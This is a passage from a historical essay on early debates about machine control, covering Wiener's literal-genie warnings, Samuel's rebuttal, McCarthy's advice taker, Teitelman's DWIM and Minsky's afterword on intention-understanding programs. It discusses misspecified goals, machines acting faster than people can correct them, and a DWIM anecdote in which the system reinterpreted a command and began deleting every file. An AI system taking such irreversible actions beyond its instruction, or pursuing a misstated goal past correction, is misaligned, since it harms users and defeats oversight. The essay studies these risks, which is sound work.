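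Wiener's comparison of machines to a Greek slave is hard to reconcile with his warning that they are literal-minded. The slave understood what his master wanted, but he had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him. The bottle factory has no wishes apart from its objective, so in one sense it is completely subservient. Wiener doesn't explain how a machine would acquire other wishes.

Wiener's comparison can hold even if the servant is entirely loyal. A master who relies on a cleverer servant for all his information will end up acting on the servant's judgement, because he can no longer tell good advice from bad. On this reading, intelligence undermines the master's control by making the servant harder to check. That fits the rest of the paper, though Wiener's word "dominated" suggests he also had something less innocent in mind.

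In *God and Golem*, Wiener describes the people who want a mechanical slave, whom he calls gadget worshippers. They are impatient with human beings, who are unreliable and answer back, and they are delighted that a machine will do the same work without time off. He compares the machine to the Slave of the Lamp, the spirit who serves Aladdin and never reproves his master for morally doubtful plans, even with "a questioning glance."

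The questioning glance matters for practical reasons as well as moral ones. The clerk would have given the manager that glance on seeing a bill for $0.00. An employer who replaces people with machines because people object can no longer learn from their objections that his instructions were wrong. Wiener suspected that some gadget worshippers wanted this, because nobody has to take the blame for a decision made by a machine that nobody fully understands.

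### Literal-minded machines that learn

In 1954 Wiener treated literal-mindedness as the mark of machines that couldn't learn, but by 1964 he had dropped that distinction. After retelling the tales in *God and Golem*, he writes that we should expect the magic of automation, and in particular of automation in which the devices learn, to be "similarly literal-minded".

His account of how a machine learns explains the change. He says that a system learns if it has some criterion of good performance and adjusts its methods so as to do better by that criterion. A game-playing machine gives each possible move a "figure of merit", a weighted total of features such as the number of squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move, and how many pieces are left. Wiener gives two possible sets of weights for these, 10:3:2 and 9:4:4. Suppose the machine has to choose between two moves with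 these invented scores:

| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Merit at 10:3:2 | Merit at 9:4:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 58 | 57 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 56 | 60 |

The machine plays A with the first set of weights and B with the second. A machine that can't learn keeps the same weights, so an opponent who finds a trick that beats it can use the trick every time. A learning machine reviews its past games, works out which weights would have correlated best with winning, and switches to those, so the trick may stop working.

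A game-playing machine can change its weights, and with them its moves, but the test of a good set of weights is still whether it wins games. The machine therefore pursues winning literally. Nothing in the procedure lets it give winning less importance, or lose on purpose to a child who would like to win.

Wiener rejects the saying that nothing comes out of a machine that people haven't put in, yet he still calls the machine literal-minded. The two views are consistent because the saying is roughly true of the goals of the machines he describes, even though they find moves and strategies that nobody gave them. People who relied on the saying thought it meant they were safe. It worries Wiener because, if people put in only the goal, the outcome depends on whether they got it right.

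Wiener's war game of 1960 already involved a learning machine with a badly chosen goal, but in *God and Golem* he states the general rule. Magic, he writes, gives you what you request, "not what you should have asked for or what you intend." Programmers before him had complained about mistaken instructions, but in Wiener's examples every instruction can be sound because the mistake is in the definition of success.

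Wiener's warning is well supported for games, where the rules determine exactly who has won. Extending it to automation in general is a prediction, and it assumes that people will set the machine's goal as a fixed rule and not revise it. Wiener knew that many human activities have no such rule. He compares them to the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules, and says that a machine can't learn to play that game well because nothing counts as playing it well.

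Some of Wiener's fairy tales fit the new version of his warning better than others. In 1960 he listed the fisherman and the jinni among tales that assume magic is literal-minded, and he put it first among the tales in *God and Golem*. But nobody in that story makes a wish. The jinni made more sense in 1954, when he stood for a machine that makes its own decisions. Wiener probably kept the story after dropping the point it illustrated. He also makes the monkey's paw more indifferent than Jacobs did. If you don't say that your son must live, he writes, you will get your £200 "whether your son lives or dies." This describes a machine with a badly stated goal very well, but the paw in Jacobs's story was meant to teach its owners a lesson.

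### Speed, hidden workings and literalness

Wiener gives several reasons why people might lose control of a machine, but he doesn't clearly separate them. He returns to speed repeatedly, and Doug Hill's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (Technology and Society, 2017) treats it as the most basic. But the bottle factory example suggests that speed alone can't do much damage.

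The number of unsold bottles is the daily surplus multiplied by the number of days before anyone steps in. Speed increases the surplus, so a slow factory that made 1,010 bottles a day would have only 1,800 left over after 180 days. Hidden workings lengthen the delay, since an owner who can see the stock can act within the week. Literalness is why there is a surplus at all. If the factory aimed to make only as many bottles as people would buy, there would be no glut, even if it ran at high speed behind locked doors.

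Literalness causes the mistake, and speed and hidden workings stop people from catching it. A literal machine that is slow and easy to inspect is mostly a nuisance, like the van that goes to 41 Mill Lane. Speed and hidden workings make any mistake more dangerous, whether it comes from a misstated goal, a burnt-out valve or a hostile jinni. The first three steps of the 1960 argument would therefore be just as worrying if machines understood us perfectly but sometimes broke down. They give us a reason to fear machines we can't correct, but they don't show that such machines will be literal-minded.

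Near the end of the 1960 paper, Wiener extends his warning about speed to any two partners who work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster. His example is science, which moves so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life. A scientist can't live long enough to see whether the work did people good. The risk depends on whether people can discover a mistake before it becomes serious, so a slow process can be as dangerous as a fast one.

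Nobody can watch the first few minutes of a nuclear war, decide that the definition of victory was incomplete, and start again. In cases like this, Wiener's conclusion holds in full, and people must either get the goal right in advance or not leave the decision to a machine.

### Keeping people in the loop

Wiener doubted that people could reliably get the goal right in advance. In *God and Golem*, he writes that a goal-seeking machine won't necessarily seek our goals unless we design it to, which requires us to foresee every step of the process. Normally we plan only so far ahead and deal with new difficulties as they come up. So most of his practical advice is about keeping people able to correct the machine.

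Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over if he found himself "driving smack into a tree." The handle works well against literalness and hidden workings, because the passenger can see the tree without knowing how the car works. It helps less against speed. If the car reaches the tree before the passenger can react, the handle is useless, and he is in the same position as the ataxia patient.

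A "failsafe" pump is designed to empty itself instead of bursting if it breaks down. Wiener approves of such devices for dangers that people already understand, but they are of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised. A forgotten condition in a goal is a danger of this kind, because anyone who had thought of it would have included it.

Wiener told U.S. News & World Report that we need machines that tell us what would happen if we pushed the nuclear button under many different circumstances, and above all when not to push it, rather than machines that tell us when to push it. Such a machine would still need good information, but its owners wouldn't have to put everything they cared about into a score. If it predicted that 40 cities would burn, they could decide against pushing the button for that reason, even if nobody had thought to write the objection down beforehand.

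Wiener goes furthest in his advice on translation. A machine that learns to translate needs some test of a good translation, and he suggests having one machine translate an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translate the Danish back into English. The result should recognisably match the original. He says that a good translation must pass this test, but that passing it may not be enough. If both machines just copied the text they received, the English would come back word for word, but the "Danish" would be English too.

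Wiener didn't believe that linguists could write a complete set of rules for good translation, then or in the foreseeable future. He thought the best hope was to have an expert human translator judge the machine's work and teach it by exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The machine might offer several versions of each sentence and let the expert choose. The translator could apply standards that had never been written into the program as rules, and would reject, for example, a supposed Danish translation that was still in English. Wiener wanted the same arrangement for medical diagnosis, where he expected that a machine following a fixed policy without a doctor would sooner or later kill people.

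## The reply that a machine is not a genie

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence, and he thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. *Science* printed his reply on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's paper. Wiener worried because a machine pursues only the aim people give it, but this reassured Samuel, who thought a machine with no aims of its own stays under its makers' control.

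Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* contains the core of the reply, in which Samuel writes that a machine "is not a genie", doesn't work by magic and has no will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the next sentence, including his jab at Wiener: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel makes an exception for the occasional malfunction.

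A machine can still look as if it wants things. Samuel answers that these "intentions" are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary intentions that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer also wrote. For example, a checkers program might give up one piece to capture two. Nobody wrote an instruction to give up that piece, but the sacrifice follows from the goal of getting ahead and the search method, both of which the programmer specified.

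Samuel extended this to machines that change their own rules. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* article, reports that Samuel expected programs that would modify their rules and even the way they modify them, and machines that would design and build more powerful machines. But he insisted that a machine can't do any of this until a person has shown it how to proceed.

Samuel also held that a gap must always remain between a machine that carries out people's wishes, however elaborately, and a machine with a will of its own. To think otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people's actions are "as mechanical as the machine's." He evidently expected readers to reject both beliefs.

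### How the checkers program learned

A game of checkers offers about 10⁴⁰ possible choices, far too many for any computer to search. Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It then chose its move assuming the opponent would always make the best reply.

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes two ways the program learned, rote learning and learning by generalization. In rote learning, the program stored positions with the scores it had computed for them. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score also came from looking three moves ahead, it had in effect looked six moves ahead.

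In learning by generalization, the program changed its scoring formula. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. Suppose the formula is

score = 4 × piece advantage + 2 × mobility + 1 × control of the centre.

The two sides have equal pieces, and the program's mobility is 3 and its control of the centre is 1. The formula gives 0 + 6 + 1 = 7. The program looks ahead and finds that, with best play, the position leads to one worth only 4. The formula scored the position too high, so the program cuts the weight on mobility from 2 to 1. The same position now scores 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, which matches. The real program used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, worked out its corrections over many positions, and replaced features that did not help.

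The program could not change the weight on piece advantage. If it could have changed every weight, it could have made its two estimates agree perfectly by setting all the weights to zero, and it would then have rated every position as equally good. Samuel had to supply what he called a sense of direction. He knew that the player with more pieces usually wins, so he set the program to favor having more pieces and let it work out the value of everything else.

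Arthur Samuel reported that his checkers program could learn to play better than he did in eight or ten hours. Playing better than Samuel was a lower standard than it sounds. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who later wrote a stronger checkers program, as saying that the early program played a respectable game and could easily beat novices.

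Wiener and Samuel agreed that Samuel had lost to his own checkers program. Wiener took this to show that programmers can't foresee what a learning machine will do, and so can't count on controlling it. Samuel told *Fortune* that the machine used no technique unknown to people, and that it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an "unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years.

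Samuel's explanation is probably right, but it supports Wiener's argument. If a person would need years to repeat the analysis behind one move, nobody can check the move before the machine plays it. This is why Wiener thought that criticism of a fast machine might come too late. Samuel was addressing whether the machine was superior to people, while Wiener was asking whether people could keep up with it.

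Samuel also argued that people will "necessarily be on top", in Burck's paraphrase, because making a machine intelligent takes more understanding than the machine itself will have. His own checkers program is hard to square with this argument. By 1964 it consistently beat him, so he couldn't have told it which moves to make. He understood how to make a machine learn, but that had not given him an equal understanding of the game.

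### Calming the fear of "giant brains"

IBM, Samuel's employer, had good commercial reasons to want computers to sound harmless. In 1949 the consultant Edmund Berkeley published the first popular book on electronic computers, *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, and the press took up the phrase. *Collier's* asked readers whether a mechanical brain could replace them. According to the historian Nathan Ensmenger in *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry*, IBM tried in the early 1950s to reassure the public that computers were not about to "take over the world's affairs".

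The worry affected even the names of the machines. *What if computer history were a romantic comedy?* (Mangrum, 2025) quotes two historians of computing who say that IBM's president, Thomas Watson Sr., insisted on calling one early machine a "calculator" because a "computer" had always been a person, and he feared the word would make people think of unemployment.

IBM partly sponsored the film *Desk Set* (1957), a romantic comedy based on a 1955 Broadway play. Spencer Tracy plays an efficiency expert who installs a computer, nicknamed Emmy, in the reference library of a television network. Katharine Hepburn plays the head librarian, who suspects he is there to get rid of her staff. IBM lent the equipment and trained people to operate it, and the film opens in an IBM showroom. By the end, Hepburn's character learns that the machine will only make her job easier.

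The film's jokes depend on the computer, Emmy, being literal. When a technician asks for information on the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, Emmy malfunctions until somebody fixes it with a bobby pin. As Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* recounts, the computer also fires the whole research staff, the head of the network, and Tracy's character, who isn't on the payroll. This is the same sort of mistake as a bill for $0.00. The scene is funny, and even reassuring, because the notices are obviously absurd and nobody has to leave. It would have resembled the cases in Wiener's lectures if the machine had also locked the doors and stopped the wages before anyone could object.

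The campaign went well beyond one film. According to Penn State, Charles Yood, then a doctoral student, found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about the fear of computers in IBM's archives. He says the office-machine industry launched a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony to Congress, against the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs. A 1961 government study of 20 companies gave the industry some support. It counted nine layoffs among the 2,800 people whose work a large new computer had changed, about 0.3%. Yood thinks the figure is a bit misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant.

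Most of this answered a fear about jobs and has little to do with whether a machine might pursue the wrong goal. But the same message, that a computer is a useful and rather dim servant, could calm both fears. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper page with a headline reporting that IBM experts said electronic brains "offer no threat". The message also came from outside the companies that sold computers. Paul Armer, who ran the computing department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, recalled in 1960 having insisted that computers did not think.

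The evidence is weaker on how IBM treated its own AI research. According to two popular histories of AI, Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* (1979) and Daniel Crevier's *AI* (1993), shareholders complained about money spent on games and salesmen reported that customers were frightened. Around 1960, the books say, IBM withdrew its broad support for AI and had its salesmen repeat that computers do only what people tell them. Both books rely heavily on interviews, so the motives they report are largely recollections. IBM can't have dropped AI completely, because Samuel was still advising its director of research in 1964 and stayed until he retired in 1966.

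Other accounts differ on whether IBM welcomed the publicity. Schaeffer says that Samuel's program appeared on television on 24 February 1956, and that Thomas Watson predicted that showing it to shareholders would add 15 points to the share price, which it did. IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* gives much the same account. *Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction for the Inquisitive Reader*, however, says that Watson Sr. did not support the checkers work because he worried about the company's image. (That book also says that Samuel was looking at the IBM 701 in 1949, about three years before IBM announced it.) IBM may well have wanted to publicize both the machine's impressive checkers and its lack of a will of its own, since a machine with both qualities would be an attractive product.

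None of this shows that IBM asked Samuel to answer Wiener, or that Samuel didn't believe what he wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), an article for social scientists, he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". That view suited IBM, but he was still saying similar things long after he left.

### Samuel's comments of 1981

In 1981 Samuel, then at Stanford, commented on Wiener's 1952 paper about automatic machinery at the request of the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981) told Masani that he had found it very hard to disagree with Wiener as much as he did "and still to write a satisfactory review." He accused Wiener of an obsession and wrote that Wiener had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer would do people a great deal of good.

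By 1981 this was a fair description of what had happened. It is weaker as a reply to Wiener's 1960 paper, because he had limited his strongest conclusion to machines that people can't interfere with in time. Most computers of the next twenty years printed payrolls and kept records, and somebody could turn them off if they went wrong, so their good performance is weak evidence about machines that nobody can stop.

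Samuel's comments also show how much he and Wiener agreed on. In the version he saved on 3 March 1981, Samuel quoted, without endorsing it, Wiener's 1952 remark that machines embody our stupidities and have no will of their own. The next day he added that this conclusion was "still valid". He also drafted but left out a complaint that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings."

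But Wiener mostly blamed people too. In his examples, the owner of the bottle factory and the officials who write the rules of the war game make the mistake. Samuel defended the computer on the grounds that the failings are human, but blaming the programmer wouldn't make anyone living near the missile bases safer.

### Herbert Simon's answer

Herbert Simon, a social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who wrote some of the first AI programs, gave the best-known answer to the slogan that a computer can do only what people program it to do. He said the slogan was true but supported none of the conclusions people usually drew from it.

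The slogan describes where a machine's behaviour comes from, but not what that behaviour can be. In 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote a program that proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic, and at least one of the program's proofs was shorter than the book's. They had given the program a method for finding proofs, but not that proof.

Simon and Newell thought that much the same is true of people. Burck reports their view that genes program a person at birth, and that everything afterwards depends on how the person absorbs and uses experience. Simon thought the free behaviour of an intelligent human could be "the product of a complex but finite and determinate set of laws." So he was willing to accept the second half of Samuel's dilemma. He could think that a machine might do everything a brain does without believing in magic, because he thought the brain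 was following a program too.

One can accept this without sharing Simon's optimism about dates. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* notes that no machine beat a reigning champion in a match until Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Simon was off by thirty years because he underestimated how hard chess is, and that mistake doesn't support the argument that programmed machines can't be intelligent.

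By 1964 Samuel had retreated a little. He acknowledged to *Fortune* that a machine as complex as the brain might be an exception and act independently of people, though he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Four years earlier, he had claimed that logic ruled this out. If enough complexity could produce an independent machine, then believing in one doesn't require believing in magic.

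To support Samuel's odds, Burck passed on an estimate that copying the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. The article's own figures don't give that result. With 10 billion cells, and as many as 10,000 connections for every one of them, the cost is

(10¹⁰ × $0.05) + (10¹⁴ × $0.01) ≈ $1 trillion,

which is a million times less.

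The researcher Bertram Raphael later made Simon's point about what he called the "stupid-computer myth". Raphael (1977), in *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 2*, agrees that a computer always follows its instructions exactly, unless a circuit fails, but denies that this limits how intelligent it can be.

Simon and Raphael were arguing about intelligence, not safety, but their answer also counts against Samuel's conclusion about safety. A machine that does only what we programmed it to do is under our control only if we know what the program will do. Turing had already pointed out that people don't see all the consequences of their instructions, and Samuel couldn't foresee his own program's best moves.

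### A machine with no will and the wrong purpose

Samuel has a good answer to part of Wiener's paper. Wiener's comparison of machines to clever Greek slaves suggests a servant with wishes of its own, but nothing in Samuel's checkers program corresponds to wishes or resentment. If a genie is a spirit like the jinni in the bottle, who makes his own decisions and may hate you, then Samuel was right that his machine was not a genie.

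The literal genie, by contrast, does exactly what you say and adds nothing of its own, which is very close to Samuel's description of a machine. He denied that a machine had a will, but the literal genie model doesn't require one. The bottle factory ruins its owner by making bottles, as he asked, and it doesn't need any goal he didn't give it.

The weak spot in Samuel's reply is the phrase "as specified in advance". Programmers can specify something other than what they intend, and only the specification gets into the machine. Suppose Samuel had wanted his program to play the version of checkers in which you win by losing all your pieces, but had forgotten to reverse the fixed weight on piece advantage. After ten hours of practice, the program would have become very good at keeping its pieces, and so at losing. Every "intention" in it would have come from Samuel, as he said, but it would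 still have been playing for the wrong result.

Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" make this worse. The delivery planner described earlier left the farm's parcel at the depot because that lowered the average delivery time. On his account, leaving it there was an intention derived from the firm's own by rules the firm supplied. That may explain where the decision came from, but nobody at the firm wanted the farmer to go without the parcel.

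Some people in 1964 thought that the machine's lack of human motives was itself the danger. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told *Fortune* that if machines really thought as people do, we would have no more reason to fear them than to fear people. But a person pursues many motives at once, even when concentrating on a single task, while a computer works only on the problem it is given. Neisser thought this did no harm in technical work, where success is fairly easy to define, but mattered a great deal in military, economic and moral decisions, where people's standards are as complicated as their motives.

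*Fortune* also described an article in *Science* by David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler, who gave the example of a computer that plots the route of a new highway. The computer accounts for the physical factors but may produce an ugly road because nobody included ugliness in the calculation. This is a small example of how a machine given the wrong purpose can go wrong without having a will.

Burck thought such warnings were one-sided. He argued that computers force people to state their problems more carefully, and that a business which left its judgement to a machine would soon lose out to smarter competitors. This is a reasonable answer for businesses, because a firm whose computer orders too much stock loses money, notices, and changes the program, or else a rival takes its customers. But competition corrects mistakes only after they happen, so it is not much use where the first mistake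 is a nuclear war.

Samuel's best defence is that a machine with no will won't resist correction. If his program had learned to keep its pieces in a game where it was supposed to lose them, he would have noticed within a game or two, reversed the weight and started again. His confidence was justified for a machine like that, which was easy to stop and only played checkers. Wiener warned about machines whose owners would find the wrong weight too late, and lacking a will does not make those machines any safer.

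## Machines built to do what was meant, and Marvin Minsky's doubts

Samuel and Wiener argued about what follows if a machine does only what people specify. Other researchers treated the need for exact instructions as a defect and tried to remove it.

### McCarthy's advice taker

In the late 1950s John McCarthy, who designed the programming language Lisp, proposed a program called the advice taker, which he planned to design with Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research. He presented the proposal at the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing had worked on the ACE.

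In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) distinguishes instructing a machine from instructing a person. A programmer gives a machine a sequence of commands. Someone instructing a person mostly describes the situation and adds a few commands to say what they want. The order of descriptions matters less, so the speaker can add an afterthought, and the listener can combine the descriptions with what they already know. McCarthy wanted a program that would draw the obvious conclusions from whatever people told it, and he called this ability common sense.

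In his example, a man sits at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. Slightly simplified, the program has these facts and rules:

- The desk and the car are at home. Home and the airport are in the same county.
- You can walk between any two places at home.
- If you are at the car, you can drive it between any two places in the county.
- If you go somewhere, you are then there.
- The man is at his desk, and he wants to be at the airport. McCarthy writes the second of these as want(at(I, airport)).
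- If a series of actions leads from the present situation to something wanted, do the first action.

The program works out that the man can walk from the desk to the car, because both are at home, and then drive to the airport, because home and the airport are in the same county. Since this gets him what he wants, the program concludes that he should walk to the car.

Nobody gave the program those steps. McCarthy argued that a machine as good as a person at finding its way around would already have nearly all these facts in memory, so you would then need to give it only the goal. A routine that answers the question "where am I" would supply the man's position.

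The advice taker would therefore still take goals literally, though not steps. The last rule applies to any plan that puts the man at the airport. If the program's facts also included how to start a neighbour's car without the key, the rule would allow a plan to take that car, because the facts cover what the man can do but not what he would be willing to do.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told the conference that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In *Discussion of the Paper*, he asked whether it might sometimes be cheaper to call a taxi, and whether the man might decide to cancel his flight. He also pointed out that the example leaves out time, although the right plan depends on when the man must reach the airport and how fast his car is.

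If someone tells the program that the man can phone for a taxi from his desk and ride in it to the airport, the last rule produces two instructions, to phone and to walk to the car. The program has no way to choose between them.

Bar-Hillel's main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory has to find the few that matter, and he didn't believe any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those that bear on a given problem and those that don't. McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as a way to think about reasoning rather than as a practical travel planner. He agreed that real problems would need a more complex model, but thought the conceptual difficulties were already present in the simple one, and that complexity would be easy to add after solving them. That was too optimistic, since he was still working on some of those difficulties in 1986.

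### "Do What I Mean"

Warren Teitelman had a more modest aim. As a graduate student at MIT he borrowed the word "advice" from McCarthy's paper for one of his own programming tools. Later, at the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, he built a feature for Lisp called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". (Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual* dates it to 1968, but Teitelman later gave 1970.)

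In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman recalls being appalled in 1960 by an error message about his misspelling of DIMENSION on line 70. If the computer could detect the mistake, he thought, it should have accepted the word and carried on. He felt like a child sent to his room. The idea for DWIM came to him one night at a teletype whose sticking keys kept doubling letters. Any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for.

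Normally, when Lisp met a name it didn't recognise, it stopped with an error. With DWIM on, it ran a correction program first, which worked as follows:

1. It took a list of names that would make sense at that point, such as the functions this user had been using.
2. It measured how far each name was from what the user had typed, allowing for common slips such as doubled or swapped letters.
3. If one name was close enough, it made the correction, told the user, and carried on.
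4. If the best match was less close, it asked the user to approve the correction.

Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, describes a user who types DEFIN instead of DEFINE while writing a function called FACT. DWIM prints "=DEFINE" and carries out the command. The user has also typed NN for N inside the function. Because fixing this would change the user's program, DWIM asks first, but it goes ahead if no answer comes within a set time. Teitelman says people would start a computation, go for coffee, and come back to find it finished, with several corrections made along the way.

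DWIM fixed these errors without any information about what the program was for. It guessed what people had meant to type, which is much easier than guessing what they wanted. It also acted mainly when the computer couldn't carry out an instruction as written. In the toy machine described earlier, it might have corrected the meaningless 711, but it would have left 211 alone, because 211 is a valid instruction to subtract.

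Teitelman knew about this second kind of mistake. He describes a user who removes a piece of information from every item on a list called ELTS, then realises that the list should have been ELEMENTS. Both lists exist, so the system detects no error. For such cases he provided another command, UNDO, which reversed what the user had just done. He called the whole system a first step, and hoped that later versions would represent "the intent behind a user request", so that users could be less specific and the system could take more initiative.

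### The deleted files

Some users disliked DWIM, which worked best on Teitelman's own typing mistakes. They said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine!", according to the entry *DWIM* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry also has the best-known story about the feature.

According to the entry, Teitelman added DWIM to the program that handled typed commands at Xerox PARC, the research centre he moved to in 1972. The text editor there kept a backup of each file under the same name with a $ at the end. One day a programmer wanted to free some disk space and typed

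delete \*$

The asterisk stands for any run of characters, so this means "delete every file whose name ends in $". There were no backup files to delete, so DWIM reported that it had found none, interpreted the command as "delete \*", and began to delete every file on the disk. The programmer stopped it with an emergency key combination after losing about half a dozen files. He later said he had been tempted to tie Teitelman to a chair in front of his workstation and type the command twice.

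A computer that followed the command literally would have looked for files ending in $, found none, and deleted nothing. The programmer had typed exactly what he meant, and he lost his files because the machine was built to guess at his meaning.

The story is poorly documented. The entry gives no date and doesn't name the victim. What looks like an older version of the glossary, reproduced in *The Jargon File*, defines DWIM without telling the story. Teitelman also leaves it out of his history, though he admits there that some people "reviled" the feature. The story has grown in the retelling, too. In the message-board post *A story about the history of IT I can't trace*, someone remembers it with Unix commands and a user who lost everything in his home directory. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because Teitelman confirms that the spelling corrector worked on the names of files the system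 couldn't find, and "\*$" is only one character away from "\*". It is probably safest to treat the story as a programmers' anecdote that may well be true.

Even as an anecdote, the story reveals a gap in Teitelman's 1972 defence of DWIM. He wrote that DWIM "almost never" made a wrong correction, and that a wrong one caused no extra trouble, because the user would have had to deal with the error anyway and could always undo the correction. This is reasonable for a misspelled function name, but not when the guess does something that nobody can undo.

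Suppose that a right guess saves the user *b* seconds and a wrong one costs *c* seconds. If the guess is right with probability *p*, acting on it beats stopping with an error message when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a right guess saves 10 seconds and a wrong one takes 30 seconds to sort out, DWIM should act whenever it is more than 75% sure (30/40). If a wrong guess instead destroys an eight-hour day's work, or 28,800 seconds, DWIM needs to be more than about 99.97% sure (28,800/28,810). DWIM decided whether to act or ask mainly by how close the spelling was, which does not indicate how much damage a mistake would do.

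### Water in the refrigerator

The programmer at PARC had a precise request, but Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued that most requests are not precise and can't be made so. Winograd had become famous for SHRDLU, a program that followed English instructions about toy blocks, but had since lost faith in that approach. Flores was a former finance minister of Chile.

*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986) is the source of the joke about water in the refrigerator that turns out to be in the cells of the eggplant.

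Defining "water" more carefully, perhaps as at least a glassful of drinkable liquid in a container, doesn't solve the problem, because each new purpose needs a different definition even when the words of the question are the same. Someone who wants to top up a car battery doesn't care whether the water is in a drinking glass, and someone trying to find out why the refrigerator is damp may want to hear about the eggplant.

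Winograd and Flores make the same point with the question "Can pigs have wings?" in a passage quoted on Wikiquote's *Terry Winograd* page. A strict logician might worry about genetic engineering, or about whether an animal with wings would still count as a pig. But anyone who asked the question seriously would have a reason, and a good answer would have to fit it. They conclude that people's implicit beliefs and assumptions "cannot all be made explicit." If they are right, no list of conditions can make a request complete.

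Winograd (1987) drew a practical lesson from this in *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, which describes a request as the start of a conversation. One person asks, and the other promises, refuses or offers something else. When the second person reports that the job is done, the first can accept it or say that it isn't what they wanted. What counts as fulfilling the request depends on how each of them understands it, and they may not find out that they disagree until the work comes back.

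He and his colleagues had built this into The Coordinator, an office message system. A user could mark a message as a request and give a date for the reply, and the program kept track of who owed whom an answer. It did this without interpreting the message, even when two people who often had lunch together sent only the word "Noon?" Teitelman hoped that computers would learn to take more initiative, but Winograd left the interpretation to people.

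McCarthy (1986) conceded part of the argument in a short reply, *Winograd's vagueness*. He complained that Winograd had hardly presented an attack to answer, but said he especially liked the question about the refrigerator. He agreed that it caused trouble for existing ways of putting knowledge into logic, and thought that dealing with it would take a considerable extension of "non-monotonic reasoning". In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when you add more. If the advice taker has concluded that the man can drive to the airport, telling it about a flat tyre won't make it withdraw the conclusion. Non-monotonic methods let a machine assume that the tyres are fine, or that "water" means water to drink, until it learns otherwise.

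Winograd and Flores have a strong case against trying to write everything down, but a weaker one against machines that understand requests, because people usually manage to answer the question about water without a complete list of conditions. Winograd later said that communicating in ordinary language depends on "real intelligence on the part of the listener", and he judged that the computers he knew didn't have it.

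### Minsky's afterword to *True Names*

Minsky, by contrast, expected machines to understand intentions, and he thought this would create new dangers. He explained why in a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*. In the novella, computer users enter a shared simulated world, use spells to act in it, and keep their real names secret from one another.

*Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984) predicts that "the days of programming as we know it are numbered". Instead of writing out procedures, people would express their intentions through gestures and examples, and huge "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Minsky thought users had always wanted this, because nobody really cares how a program works, only what it does.

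He then describes three risks. The first comes from letting a servant choose how to achieve our goals. Minsky writes that the more methods the servant can use, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and that we may find out too late that it has misinterpreted our goals, "perhaps even maliciously." He cites Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw as examples.

Wiener had used the last two tales for much the same purpose, but Minsky approaches them from a programmer's point of view. Programmers had complained for decades that machines did only what they were told, not what the programmers wanted. The obvious fix is to state the result you want and let the machine work out how to achieve it. In Minsky's account, this fix creates the genie problem, because it puts you in the position of someone making a wish.

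In the airport example, if the advice taker knows only about walking and driving the man's own car, he can check every plan it might produce. If it also knows about taxis, loans, forged tickets and the neighbour's car, he can't check them all, and some will be plans he would have ruled out if he had thought of them. But an advice taker that can find methods he hadn't thought of is also much more useful.

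It can be safe to leave the means to something you don't understand, as Minsky's own afterword shows. Much of it is about how little people know about how their own bodies and minds work. To turn while walking, you tip yourself slightly so that you begin to fall towards the inside of the turn, then catch yourself on the next step. Hundreds of muscles, bones and joints are involved, but all you consciously think is "Go that way!" This works well enough, presumably because your legs can make the turn in only a few ways and you notice at once if something goes wrong. Minsky's servants would have far more options, and their owners might not notice a mistake until it was too late to reverse it.

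The second risk is self-deception. People like to say that they know what they want but can't quite express it. Minsky thinks this assumes a simple inner self that has well-defined wishes and only needs a better way to express them, and he replies that "we simply aren't made that way."

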